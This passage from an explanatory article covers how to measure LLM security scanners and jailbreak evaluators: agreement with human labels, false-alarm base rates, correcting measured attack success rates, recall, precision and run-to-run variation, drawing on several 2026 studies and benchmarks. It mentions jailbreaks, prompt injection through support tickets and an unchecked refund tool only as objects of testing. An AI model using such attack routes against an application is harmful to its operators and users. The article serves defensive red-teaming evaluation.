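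The three repeat runs also add less evidence than three independent runs would. The targets ran at temperature 0, which makes a model's output almost the same each time, so most of the repeated pairs are close copies.

### Evaluators against human labels

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, avoided a model as reference. They ran eight evaluators on 1,040 responses from two older Llama models under one kind of attack. The first author labelled all 1,040 and found 48 successes, a rate of 4.6%. The counts for four of the evaluators follow from their reported errors:

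| Evaluator | Successes reported | Of these, real | Real successes missed | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 68 | 41 | 7 | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 65 | 45 | 3 | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 33 | 27 | 21 | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 58 | 13 | 35 | 5.6% |

OpenAI Moderation gives the success rate closest to the human one because its misses and false alarms nearly cancel out, but only 13 of its 58 reported successes are real. A scanner with this evaluator would give a developer a fair estimate of how often attacks succeed, but its list of successful attacks, which matters more for finding vulnerabilities, would be mostly wrong.

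Some of these errors are mistakes. OpenAI Moderation evaluates only the response, not the request, and it flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. Other errors come from different definitions of success. In one of the paper's examples, a model that was asked for fake news wrote an obviously joking headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and added that it was false. A rule that checks for refusal phrases counts this as a successful attack, but a human may decide that it could not plausibly cause harm.

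The scoring rule also affects the measured success rate. When a judge rated responses from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 or more as success gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5 gave 1.3%. The choice of evaluator changed which of the two Llama models looked safer. The older model had the higher success rate under the HarmBench classifier (4.4% against 1.9%) but the lower rate under OpenAI Moderation (3.5% against 7.7%). The human labels showed little difference between the models, but Wan and colleagues acknowledge that these labels come from one person and so represent one defensible reading of success.

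*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is more pessimistic about judges. It compared four of them with human labels on responses to several kinds of attack and found accuracy only slightly better than chance. But the test was unusually hard because another judge had already flagged all 6,642 responses in the dataset as harmful, which removed the many obvious refusals that any evaluator gets right. According to the paper's counts, people rated only 1,437 (22%) of these responses harmful. The text reverses the percentages, but it also notes that the number of samples falls as harmfulness rises, which supports the counts.

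The study also found that the judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously and still contradicted the human labels. Low disagreement between two evaluators, as in garak's three stable categories, may therefore only mean that both make the same mistakes, though high disagreement still proves that at least one of them is often wrong.

### When real successes are rare

An evaluator that is right 95% of the time can still produce mostly false alarms. In an invented example, a scanner makes 1,000 attempts against the support agent, and 20 succeed. Its evaluator catches 95% of the successes and mislabels 5% of the failures as successes.

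| | Labelled success | Labelled failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Real failures | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 68 | 932 | 1,000 |

The scanner reports 68 successes, of which 19 are real, so its success labels have a precision of 28%. This is precision over attempts, which can differ from the precision of the findings that the scanner compiles from them. The measured attack success rate is 6.8%, while the true rate is 2%. The measured rate is too high because there are 49 failures for every real success, so mislabelling even 5% of the failures produces more than twice as many false successes as there are real ones.

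Suppose the developer fixes every flaw, so that no attempt succeeds. The evaluator will still mislabel about 50 of the 1,000 failures as successes, so the measured rate will be 5%. The developer would see the rate fall from 6.8% to 5% and might conclude that the fix had mostly failed.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the general relationship. Let t be the true success rate, s the share of real successes that the evaluator catches, and f the share of failures that it labels as successes. The rate p that the scanner should be expected to report is:

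p = s × t + f × (1 − t)

With s = 0.95 and f = 0.05, the reported rate is too high when the true rate is below 50% and too low when it is above 50%. At exactly 50%, the two kinds of error cancel. Such an evaluator therefore overstates the rate for a well-defended application, where few attacks work.

The formula also shows how the same judge can make two equally vulnerable targets appear different. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems with a true success rate of 50% and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The measured success rate is 46% for the first system, where the judge correctly labels 76% of successes and mislabels 16% of failures. It is 60% for the second, where the judge correctly labels 90% of successes and mislabels 30% of failures.

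Repeated attempts make false alarms even more likely. Some evaluations count an attack as successful if any of several responses is labeled a success. If the target never complies and the judge independently mislabels 5% of responses, the chance of at least one false success in 50 tries is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. A similar effect seems to have affected the results for "best-of-N", an attack that tries up to 10,000 variations of a prompt. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, it had the highest reported success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest after correction for the judge's false alarms.

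### Correcting the measured rate

If the evaluator's error rates are known, one can rearrange the formula to recover the true rate:

t = (p − f) / (s − f)

For the support agent, this gives (0.068 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.018 / 0.90 = 0.02, the true 2%. The numerator subtracts from the reported rate the rate the scanner would report if no attack worked. The denominator is the difference between the rates it would report if every attack worked and if none did.

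This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, named after a 1978 paper on estimating prevalence with imperfect tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges. To estimate s and f, people and the evaluator both label a separate calibration sample of responses.

The correction recovers the rate but doesn't identify which 19 of the 68 reported successes are real. It is therefore useful for tracking how well an application resists attacks, but much less useful for compiling findings.

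The correction can also be badly wrong when successes are rare, because small errors in f then change the result a great deal. If the calibration sample gave an estimate of 4% for f, the corrected rate would be 3.1%. With an estimate of 6% it would be 0.9%, and with 7% it would be slightly negative, which is impossible.

Lee and colleagues provide a way to calculate this uncertainty. Leaving aside their adjustments for small samples, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately:

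[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + t² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)²

n is the number of attempts in the scan, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of real failures and real successes in the calibration sample. With 200 of each, the 95% interval around the corrected 2% is about 3.7 points either way, so the true rate could be anywhere from zero to nearly 6%. Most of this uncertainty comes from the estimate of f. Reading the 68 reported successes would be easier than labeling 400 calibration responses, and would identify the 19 real ones. Reading a sample of the other 932 attempts would help estimate how many successes the evaluator missed.

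The correction divides by s − f, so it magnifies errors in the measured rate when the evaluator is weak. If an evaluator catches 60% of successes (s) and mislabels 50% of failures (f), a one-point error in the measured rate becomes a ten-point error in the corrected rate. If s equals f, the labels carry no information about success and the correction is undefined. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) cites earlier work in epidemiology which found that the corrected estimate can have a larger average error than the raw one.

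Values of s and f measured on one target can be reused for another only if the evaluator makes errors at the same rates on both. Fiedler tested this assumption on two models' answers to exam questions, not on attacks, using human-made answer keys. In biology, one judge's s − f was 0.18 for the first model's answers and 0.53 for the second's. In one case, using the same error rates for both models led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which was more accurate.

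The same thing could easily happen with attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report that judges often mistook a particular kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 for compliance, but rarely made this mistake with other models. They recommend measuring a judge's errors separately for each target and each attack method. The same problem can arise when a single application changes. If the developer of the support agent adds a filter that words its refusals differently, the evaluator may mislabel those refusals more often than the old ones. A correction based on the old error rates would then understate how much the filter had helped.

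## Recall: the share of known vulnerabilities found

Recall is the number of vulnerabilities in the reference set that the scanner found, divided by the total number in the set:

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Here TP is the number of distinct vulnerabilities found and FN is the number missed. Scanner A found 14 of the support agent's 20 vulnerabilities and missed 6, so its recall is 14 / (14 + 6) = 70%. Scanner B found 9 and missed 11, which gives 45%.

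Dividing A's 18 matching findings by 20 would wrongly give 90%, and a scanner that reported every vulnerability twice would reach 200%. The formula leaves out false alarms, so A could add a hundred of them to its report without lowering its recall.

### Vulnerabilities missing from the list

The denominator contains only the vulnerabilities the testers know about. Adding A's two unlisted findings raises its recall to 16 of 22, or 73%. If an expert then discovers ten more vulnerabilities that A missed, its recall falls to 16 of 32, or 50%.

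Adding vulnerabilities to the list of known ones raises a scanner's recall if the scanner found a larger share of the added vulnerabilities than of the original list. Adding a scanner's own unlisted findings therefore always favours that scanner, because it found all of them.

Tal, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work*, faced this problem with ordinary software. Their benchmark, Snyk VulnBench 2.0, lists 108 vulnerabilities in 20 open-source web applications. They tested nine configurations, each a tool with particular settings and, in most cases, a language model. Snyk Code, a conventional analyser that uses no language model, found 89 of the 108 vulnerabilities. Claude Code's built-in security review, running Opus 5 at a very high effort setting, found 85. All the authors work for Snyk, which makes Snyk Code.

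Tal and colleagues also reviewed some findings that matched nothing on the list and confirmed seven more vulnerabilities, none of which Snyk Code had reported. Adding these would lower Snyk Code's recall from 82.4% to 77.4%. The Claude Code configurations had reported six of the seven between them. If the Opus 5 configuration reported all six, its recall would rise from 78.7% to 79.1% and it would take the lead. But this comparison would be unfair to Snyk Code, because the reviewers looked only at candidates that Snyk Code had not reported. They did not add the seven to the list.

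When no list exists, testers sometimes pool the confirmed findings of every scanner and use the pool as the denominator. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* did this for the code of a production gateway that passes requests to language models. Its 24 configurations together found 265 distinct security vulnerabilities, of which the best configuration found 160 (60.4%) in two runs. Its true recall is probably lower, because the pool leaves out any vulnerability that all 24 missed. The researchers confirmed another 65 flaws, counting ordinary bugs as well as vulnerabilities, that none of these runs had found. Recall measured this way also depends on which other scanners took part, and would always be 100% if there were only one scanner in the pool.

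### Estimating the total from two scanners

Capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals, can also estimate how many vulnerabilities remain undiscovered. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, ecologists catch some, mark them, release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked. For vulnerabilities, the results of two scanners can take the place of the two catches.

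A found 14 vulnerabilities in the reference set, B found 9, and 7 appear in both results. A therefore found 7 of B's 9, or 78%. If B's nine are a fair sample of all the vulnerabilities, then A found about 78% of the total, and the total is about 14 / 0.78 = 18. In general, with n₁ and n₂ vulnerabilities found by the two scanners and m found by both:

estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m = 14 × 9 / 7 = 18

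The true number is 20. The two scanners together found 16, so 4 vulnerabilities remain, but the estimate implies only 2. With counts this small, the estimate is also very sensitive to the overlap. It would be 21 if the scanners had 6 vulnerabilities in common, and about 16 if they had 8.

The formula assumes that a vulnerability found by A is no more likely than any other to be found by B. This is usually false, because some flaws are easy for every scanner. Suppose each scanner has a 90% chance of finding each of an application's 10 easy flaws and a 10% chance of finding each of its 10 hard ones. On average, each scanner finds 10 flaws, and the two have 10 × 0.9² + 10 × 0.1² = 8.2 in common. The estimated total is 10 × 10 / 8.2, or about 12, when it should be 20. Nearly all of the overlap consists of easy flaws, so the formula mostly counts those.

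The counts in VulnBench 2.0 illustrate the problem, though Tal and colleagues don't use the method themselves. Snyk Code and Claude Code, which work very differently, found 89 and 85 vulnerabilities, with 73 in common. That gives an estimate of 89 × 85 / 73 ≈ 104, close to the 108 on the list. Another Claude Code configuration, which used the same model at a lower effort setting and had access to Snyk Code's results, found 80 vulnerabilities, all of which the first configuration had also found. The estimate from the two Claude Code configurations is 85 × 80 / 80 = 85, which implies that they missed nothing, although they missed 23 vulnerabilities on the list.

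Scanners that look in different places make the estimate too high. If one tests only the chat window and the other only the surrounding code, they will find few of the same vulnerabilities. If they find none in common, the formula divides by zero. Wrong findings also inflate the estimate. If testers forgot to remove A's 10 wrong findings and B's 1, they would get 24 × 10 / 7, or about 34. If two scanners are similar and people have checked their findings, the estimate is therefore best treated as a rough minimum.

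### Pooled and averaged recall

There are two ways to combine recall across several applications. Suppose a scanner finds 9 of 10 known vulnerabilities in one application and 0 of 2 in another. Pooled recall, also called micro recall, is the total number found divided by the total number known, or 9 / 12 = 75%. Averaged recall, also called macro recall, is the mean of the applications' individual recalls, or (90% + 0%) / 2 = 45%.

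VulnBench 2.0 uses averaged recall as its main measure and gives the pooled counts beside it. Five of its configurations compare as follows:

| Configuration | Found, of 108 | Pooled recall | Averaged recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snyk Code | 89 | 82.4% | 82.4% |
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | 85 | 78.7% | 79.3% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 5 | 73 | 67.6% | 67.0% |
| Codex Security, GPT-5.6 Luna | 45 | 41.7% | 41.2% |
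| Codex Security, GPT-5.6 Sol | 34 | 31.5% | 29.2% |

The choice makes little difference here because each application has between 2 and 10 vulnerabilities, so none of them dominates the total. It could matter much more in AgentXploit-Bench, where one project supplies 22 of the 72 vulnerabilities. (The low scores for OpenAI's Codex Security owe a lot to a strict matching rule. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it pointed to the right file for 80 vulnerabilities but was often a few lines off.)

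Averaged recall is more useful to a developer who wants to predict how a scanner will do on another application. Pooled recall is more useful to a company that wants to know what share of all its vulnerabilities a scanner would find. The average is more sensitive to small applications. Finding one more vulnerability in an application that has two adds 2.5 percentage points to the average over 20 applications, but only 0.9 points to the pooled figure.

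To see how much recall depended on the choice of applications, Tal and colleagues repeatedly drew new sets of 20 applications from the originals, allowing repeats. The middle 95% of recall values ranged from 74.0% to 90.5% for Snyk Code and from 71.6% to 86.7% for Claude Code with Opus 5. Of the 28 vulnerabilities that only one of the two scanners found, Snyk Code found 16 and Claude Code found 12. Two equally good scanners would produce a split at least this uneven more than half the time, so the test doesn't show which is better.

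### Recall by type of vulnerability

Snyk Code and Claude Code found similar totals but differed widely on three types of vulnerability. The instructions built into Claude Code's security review tell the model to ignore one of these types and to report the other two only when it is extremely confident. The three types account for 20 of the 108 vulnerabilities, of which Snyk Code found 18 and Claude Code found 9. Of 81 vulnerabilities of other types, Claude Code found 71 and Snyk Code found 67.

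Tal and colleagues then reran the same model on 19 of the applications with their own prompt in place of the built-in instructions. It found 16 of the 20, and its results on the other types barely changed. Most of the gap seems to have come from the instructions rather than the model. A developer who saw only the 79% total would have no reason to suspect this or change the prompt.

Snyk Code found none of the three listed vulnerabilities in which the application fails to control which records or fields a user may access or change, while each Claude Code configuration found two or three. Three cases are too few to establish a rate, but Duarte, Oke and colleagues (2026), in *ABSENTIA*, tested scanners on 30 published vulnerabilities of this general kind in ordinary web applications. CodeQL and Semgrep, two widely used rule-based scanners, found none. ABSENTIA, which uses a language model to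 work out what each part of an application should permit, found 19.

This result is worrying for LLM applications. The support agent's refund tool has this sort of flaw, because it never checks who placed the order. A rule-based scanner could miss that flaw and still have high recall on a list made up mostly of other kinds of flaws.

Recall can also vary with the programming language. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) gave ten inexpensive language models the source files containing 95 published vulnerabilities. After four passes, the median model had found 81% of those in JavaScript, 63% in PHP and 31% in C. The study comes from AISLE, a company that sells vulnerability scanning, and uses vulnerabilities that AISLE's own system had discovered.

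Breaking recall down this way quickly leaves few vulnerabilities in each group. If the support agent's 20 vulnerabilities were split evenly among five types, finding one more would raise recall for its type by 25 percentage points. The counts should therefore appear next to the percentages.

### When a defence stops the test

Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, measured recall on imitation LLM applications. The study uses five categories from the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, a community list of the most serious risks. The targets were four small programs that imitate a chatbot's interface without a language model behind it:

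- One had no defences.
- One refused prompts containing known attack phrases.
- One limited usage. It capped the length of replies, allowed only one model, and accepted at most five requests per second.
- One had all of these defences, required a login to reach its tools, and removed credentials from its replies.

Before the first run, Maiorano wrote down what each attack should achieve on each target. These expectations covered 20 combinations of category and target, with a finding expected in 12 and none in the other 8. The scanner reported findings in 9 of the 12 and in none of the 8, so its recall was 9 / 12 = 0.75 and precision was 9 / 9 = 1.00.

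These measures are coarse. A combination counts as found after a single finding, so the scanner's 12 jailbreak findings on the undefended target count only once. The precision figure also leaves out the scanner's conventional web tests, which produced 37 findings on the fully defended target, most of them false alarms.

All three misses were on the target that limited usage. Maiorano had expected jailbreaks and leaks of sensitive information and the developer's hidden instructions to work there, because nothing in the target was designed to stop them. But the target rejected requests above five per second, and the scanner exceeded that limit, so the attacks never took effect. Maiorano argues that these misses aren't really errors, since the scanner could have avoided them only by reporting attacks that had not happened.

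Recall measures the share of the target's vulnerabilities that a scanner finds, not how accurately the scanner describes its own attempts, and these vulnerabilities were very probably still there. In a separate experiment, Maiorano sent 60 attack prompts to the same target slowly enough to stay under the limit, and the target blocked none of them. An attacker could also stay under the limit by waiting a second between messages. The experiment isn't quite proof, because it recorded whether the target blocked a prompt, not whether the attack did any harm.

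It therefore seems better to count all three as misses. The scanner could have avoided them without inventing findings, by slowing down when the target began rejecting requests or at least reporting that it couldn't complete the test. Maiorano also notes that a rate limit can hide a separate disclosure problem, which would return if the developer later removed the limit. A report that omitted the problem would leave the developer unprepared for its return.

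### Vulnerabilities that the scanner never examines

A scanner can also miss a vulnerability because it never looks in the right place. Duarte and colleagues measured this separately. ABSENTIA first maps an application's routes, which are the addresses at which it accepts requests. A language model then examines each route, lists what it should guarantee (for example, that customers can see only their own invoices), and looks for a request that would break the guarantee. Recall is the product of the two steps:

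recall = share of vulnerabilities examined × share of those reported

The map included the vulnerable route in 27 of the 30 cases, and the model reported the flaw in 19 of those 27. Recall was therefore 27/30 × 19/27 = 19/30, or 63%. A stronger model reported the flaw in 22 of the 27 cases but recovered none of the three routes missing from the map.

In VulnBench 2.0, a scanner called DeepSec lost far more at this stage. It uses simple rules to choose which files its language model should read, and these rules selected a relevant file for only 56 of the 108 vulnerabilities, so its recall could not have exceeded 52% with any model.

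A scanner that attacks a running LLM application must first reach every channel through which an attacker can send text. If it sends only chat messages, it can't find a flaw that lets an attacker give the agent instructions through a support ticket. OWASP AI Exchange recommends that testers state which kinds of threat they didn't test, and treats these gaps as findings.

### Recall over repeated runs

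A scanner built on a language model may find a vulnerability in one run and miss it in the next. Duarte and colleagues therefore give three figures. Suppose a test has N vulnerabilities and k runs, and the scanner finds vulnerability i in cᵢ of them. Then:

recall of one run = (1/N) × Σ cᵢ/k  
recall of any run = (number of vulnerabilities with cᵢ ≥ 1) / N  
recall of all runs = (number of vulnerabilities with cᵢ = k) / N

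ABSENTIA scanned the eight smallest applications in the test five times each. Each application had one known vulnerability. ABSENTIA found four of the vulnerabilities in every run, one in four runs, one in three runs, and two in none. Its average recall in a single run was therefore (4 + 0.8 + 0.6) / 8, or 68%. Recall is 6 / 8, or 75%, if we count vulnerabilities found in at least one run, and 4 / 8, or 50%, if we count only those found in all five.

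If each run had an independent 68% chance of finding each vulnerability, five runs would find nearly all of them at least once but only about 14% all five times. The actual figures are much closer together because ABSENTIA found most of the vulnerabilities either in every run or in none, so running it again helps only with the ones it found in some runs.

Recall also depends on the number of runs, k. As k grows, the share of known vulnerabilities found in at least one run can only rise or stay the same, and the share found in every run can only fall or stay the same. After three runs, ABSENTIA's recall by the second measure was 62%, because one of the two unstable vulnerabilities had appeared in all three. After five runs, it was 50%.

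Studies disagree about how large this variation is. In HoF-Bench, a single pass found on average 68% of what the same model found in four passes. When a model found a vulnerability in any of the four passes, it missed the same vulnerability in at least one other pass 62% of the time. Snyk (2026) reports much steadier results from an earlier benchmark, VulnBench JS 1.0, in which 134 of 158 matches to known vulnerabilities (85%) recurred in all five runs. But its ten applications were small, and a finding only had to name the right type of vulnerability to count as a match. Its list of known vulnerabilities also came from Snyk's own analyser, so it probably favoured flaws with familiar patterns. HoF-Bench uses large real projects and requires the finding to describe the same flaw.

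*Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection* (2026), an ICML workshop paper by three of the HoF-Bench researchers, ran each of 50 models ten times. The best model would find 26.7 of 50 published vulnerabilities on average in one run. The researchers deliberately chose vulnerabilities that models find only some of the time, so the test exaggerates how much results vary between runs in ordinary use. It is more useful for comparing ways to deal with that variation. A user would have to spend $41 on repeated runs of the best model to have an 80% chance of finding at least 45 of the 50, but less than $1 on a mix of cheap models.

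HoF-Bench found a smaller benefit from mixing models. One pass from each of the four leading models found 68 vulnerabilities on average, while four passes of the best model found 65. Repeated passes of one model tend to miss the same vulnerabilities, some of which other models find.

Which of the three figures matters depends on how people use the scanner. The recall of one run matters to a developer who runs it once. A security team that runs it five times and reads every report can expect the recall of any run, at five times the cost and with the false alarms of all five. The recall of all runs matters when a developer rescans the application after a fix and takes a missing finding as a sign that the fix worked, because the scanner may only have missed the flaw this time.

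An LLM application's replies also vary between runs, so even a fixed list of prompts can give different results. OWASP AI Exchange therefore recommends running tests several times and reporting how often each attack works.

### Time, tokens and queries

Recall is hard to interpret without knowing the scanner's budget, because more runs can find more vulnerabilities. For a scanner that attacks a running application, an important part of that budget is the number of queries. If an attack prompt makes the support agent leak an address in 2% of attempts, the chance of at least one leak in n attempts is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. This is 18% for 10 attempts and 87% for 100, and it takes about 150 attempts to reach 95%. A scanner that tries each prompt 10 times will therefore usually miss a leak that it would usually find by trying each prompt 100 times.

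Repeating every prompt 150 times is expensive. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) suggests trying each prompt a few times, using the results and the prompts' features to predict which ones are most likely to fail later, and using the remaining attempts on those. Testers also need to plan how fast they send queries, given what happened to Maiorano's scanner.

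The main resources used by scanners that read code are time and tokens (the pieces of text that the model processes). Snyk Code scanned all 20 applications in VulnBench 2.0 in 8 minutes, while the Claude Code and Codex Security configurations took between 2.4 and 8.9 hours. A run of ABSENTIA costs $44 for the median application and $316 for the most expensive. Duarte and colleagues could afford to repeat it only on the small applications, so nobody knows whether it is equally stable on large ones.

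Spending more doesn't reliably raise recall. In Codex Security, GPT-5.6 Sol cost 35 times as much as GPT-5.6 Luna and found 11 fewer vulnerabilities. In Claude Code, Opus 5 cost 4.2 times as much as Sonnet 5 and found 12 more. Each configuration ran only once, so the exact ratios could easily change. The strict matching rule also affects the Codex Security comparison.

A scanner can also use far fewer steps than it is allowed. As a comparison for ABSENTIA, Duarte and colleagues had the same model search each application without a map of its routes, with a limit of 200 steps. It used 59 on average, and in 24 of 30 cases it ended the search as complete. It found 3 of the 30 vulnerabilities. Raising the limit would probably not have helped, though someone who knew only the limit might blame it for the low recall.

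Comparisons of recall between scanners should also account for how many queries each scanner used. If A had used 5,000 queries to find its 14 vulnerabilities and B had stopped after 500, their recalls of 70% and 45% would not show which scanner finds more with the same number of queries. The testers could count what A had found after its first 500 queries, or let B continue to 5,000.

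## Precision: the share of findings that are correct

Precision is the number of correct findings divided by the total number of findings:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Here TP is the number of correct findings and FP is the number of wrong ones. In the formula for recall, TP was the number of distinct vulnerabilities found, so one scanner can have two values of TP. The formula for precision doesn't include missed vulnerabilities, so Scanner B, which made 9 correct findings and 1 wrong one, has a precision of 90% even though it missed 11 of the support agent's 20 vulnerabilities.

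### Several precisions for one scanner

Scanner A is harder to score, because 2 of its 30 findings are correct but unlisted, and the 18 that match the reference set cover only 14 vulnerabilities. If the other 12 findings are all different from one another, A made 26 distinct findings. Its precision depends on whether testers count repeated findings and whether they give credit for the unlisted ones:

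| | Unlisted findings count as wrong | Unlisted findings count as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Every finding | 18 / 30 = 60% | 20 / 30 = 67% |
| Distinct findings only | 14 / 26 = 54% | 16 / 26 = 62% |

The 60% is the share of A's findings that match known vulnerabilities. It is easy to calculate because nobody has to examine the unmatched findings. However, a scanner can raise it by reporting the same known vulnerability several times. If A reported each of the 14 known vulnerabilities it found ten times, 140 of its 152 findings would match and its precision would be 92%.

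Counting distinct findings removes this advantage. It also makes precision easier to compare with recall, since both then count each vulnerability once. Automatic matching would give 54% before anyone reviewed the unmatched findings. The 62% is more useful because it is the share of A's distinct findings that are real, but calculating it requires that review.

A developer who reads every finding will see that 67% of them describe a real problem, though 4 of the 20 correct findings repeat an earlier one.

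Scanner B has no repeated or unlisted findings, so its precision is 90% in all four versions, higher than A's in each. The choice of version matters more when two scanners have similar precision. A scanner that scored 58% in every version would score higher than A in one and lower in the other three.

### Correct findings that are not on the list

Liang and colleagues report two of these versions for the five OpenHands candidates they checked by hand. Precision is 2/5 (40%) if only the two vulnerabilities within the test's scope count as correct, and 3/5 (60%) if the real security problem outside that scope also counts. The lower figure measures how well the output fits the benchmark, and the higher one measures how often a candidate is worth an analyst's attention.

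Neither figure is strong evidence of the scanner's precision in general, as Liang and colleagues acknowledge. All five candidates come from one repository, and a different judgement about a single candidate would change the result by 20 percentage points. Even if the five were a random sample of the scanner's output, the 95% interval around 60% would run from about 15% to 95%. The meaning of "in scope" is also unclear. The benchmark contains only one OpenHands vulnerability, yet two candidates count as in scope, so either both describe the same flaw or the scope is broader than the listed vulnerability.

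The eight unlisted vulnerabilities the scanner found during the tests come from four other projects. For example, GPT_Academic saves users' conversations, including API keys, in a plain-text log, and GPT-Researcher runs commands from user-supplied configurations. At least one of the eight is debatable. AutoGPT lets the model copy any public code repository without checking whether it is trustworthy, and some developers would call that a feature.

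These eight are only the successes from those four projects. Precision also depends on the wrong candidates, and Liang and colleagues checked every candidate only for OpenHands. The eight therefore can't be added to the three real problems in OpenHands to report a precision of 11/13, or 85%.

Unlisted findings make measured precision a lower bound. Suppose a scanner makes N findings, of which M match the reference set and U are correct but unlisted. Then:

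measured precision = M / N  
true precision = (M + U) / N

Measured precision is too low by U / N, which for Scanner A is 2/30, or about 7 percentage points. This assumes that the M matches are correct. If the matching rule is so loose that wrong findings match, measured precision can also be too high.

The gap differs between scanners, so it can change their ranking. A scanner that finds unlisted flaws loses the most, even though developers want it to find them. In an extreme case, Mecca and colleagues tested their scanner on 130 skills labelled as normal. Its precision measured against the labels was 0%, but reviewers confirmed 74 of its 87 findings, or 85%.

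Checking every unmatched finding takes a lot of work, but reviewers can estimate precision from a random sample. Suppose a scanner makes 500 findings, of which 100 match the list. Reviewers check a random 40 of the other 400 and confirm 10. About a quarter of the 400 are then probably real, which raises the estimated precision from 20% to 40%. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval is wide, from about 30% to 53%.

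### Repaired code as a safe case

Testers can also count false alarms by running the scanner on something they know is safe. If the shop adds the missing ownership check to the refund tool, testers can count any later finding that the tool ignores ownership as wrong without investigating it. A set of such cases also lets them calculate a false-positive rate, the share of safe cases that the scanner flags.

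In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built pairs of this kind from ordinary software. They collected 265 past code changes that introduced vulnerabilities into projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL, and made a second version of each change that included the later repair. For most pairs, they ran the same attack input on the code before the change, after the change, and with the repair. The attack normally had to succeed on the code after the change and fail on the other two versions. People decided 48 cases that automatic checks couldn't settle.

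A repaired version is safe only from the flaw that the developers repaired. The same change may contain other vulnerabilities, so a finding about the repaired version isn't necessarily a false alarm. For example, the refund tool could check ownership and still accept a negative amount.

Even counting false alarms about the repaired flaw is easy to get wrong. Yang and colleagues ran eight models as code reviewers, and a judge model decided whether each report had detected the flaw. On the repaired versions, the judge never recorded a detection. This looks like a false-positive rate of zero, but the scoring rule makes it almost inevitable:

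detection = the report describes the flaw AND the flaw is present in the code

The second condition is always false for correctly repaired code, so a model that wrongly reports the old flaw would receive the same verdict as a model that reports nothing. To count false alarms, the judge would have to decide only whether the model reported that the flaw exists. Yang and colleagues point this out and report neither a false-positive rate nor precision.

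Some indirect evidence suggests that the models detected the repairs. Seven of the eight reported 4% to 31% fewer findings on the repaired versions. When a model's only finding on the vulnerable version was correct, its report on the repaired version was empty almost half the time, compared with about one time in six when that finding was wrong.

Most of the non-empty reports still named a file involved in the original flaw. A test that matched findings by file alone would have recorded a false alarm in about three out of four scans of repaired code, including scans that correctly reported a different problem in the same file.

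### Code that looks vulnerable but is safe

Code can also contain a dangerous pattern that does no harm because something else blocks the attack. The support agent's model might approve a refund for anybody's order, while the payment service rejects any refund the customer isn't entitled to. A scanner that checks only the agent's reply would report a flaw that doesn't exist.

AWS's *The state of AI for security* introduced a test built from such cases in 2026. This Deception Benchmark covers ordinary code, not LLM applications, and asks a model to label each sample vulnerable or safe. It has 9,695 scored samples of two kinds:

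- In 6,988 samples, the vulnerable and safe variants differ by a small fix in the code. For instance, a web page may put a user's input into a database query, but in a form that the database never treats as a command.
- In the other 2,707, the code is the same and only its surroundings differ. A network rule may stop a server from reaching the internal addresses that an attacker wants it to contact.

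AWS tested 12 models with two prompts. One asked directly for a verdict, and the other, called "proof-of-exploit", apparently required the model to show how an attack would work. Each model had one pass and no tools. The table shows four of the models, with precision calculated from AWS's accuracy and error rates. Those rates imply that about 52% of the samples are vulnerable.

| Model | Prompt | Safe samples flagged | Vulnerable samples missed | Precision |
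|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Direct | 81.0% | 1.5% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | Proof-of-exploit | 10.1% | 33.6% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Direct | 41.5% | 5.2% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Proof-of-exploit | 24.9% | 16.8% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Direct | 91.3% | 0.1% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Proof-of-exploit | 42.7% | 7.0% | 70% |
| Mistral Large | Direct | 99.0% | 0.0% | 52% |
| Mistral Large | Proof-of-exploit | 49.3% | 20.6% | 63% |

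With the direct prompt, Mistral Large labelled nearly everything vulnerable. Its 100% recall and 52% precision are what a program that always answered "vulnerable" would score. With the proof-of-exploit prompt, every model raised fewer false alarms but missed more real vulnerabilities. AWS's minimum standard for production use was a rate below 10% for both kinds of error, and no model met it with either prompt.

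These rates would probably be lower on everyday code. AWS tested candidate samples on leading models and discarded those that the models easily got right, so the benchmark contains mainly code that they tend to misclassify. The precision figures also depend on about half of the samples being vulnerable. With the same error rates, GPT-5.4's 88% precision would fall to about 26% if only one sample in 20 were vulnerable. A scanner that can run the code and try the attack also has evidence that these models lacked.

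AWS has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells security tools and one of the 12 models, Nova 2 Lite, is Amazon's own. The results show no obvious favouritism, as Nova had the fourth-lowest accuracy with the proof-of-exploit prompt.

A bigger concern is that AWS keeps the labels secret. This stops developers from training models on the answers, but it also means outsiders can't check the labels. AWS says people reviewed 100 randomly chosen samples and found no wrong labels, which is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%.

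### When every skill gets a finding

For agent skills, an obvious shortcut is to scan skills from a trusted publisher and count every finding as a false alarm. In *SkillMutator*, Kim, Song and Shin (2026) ran seven scanners on 17 unmodified official skills from Anthropic. The three rule-based or commercial scanners each flagged 4 to 9 of the skills. The four scanners based on language models each flagged all 17, with 109 to 163 findings per scanner.

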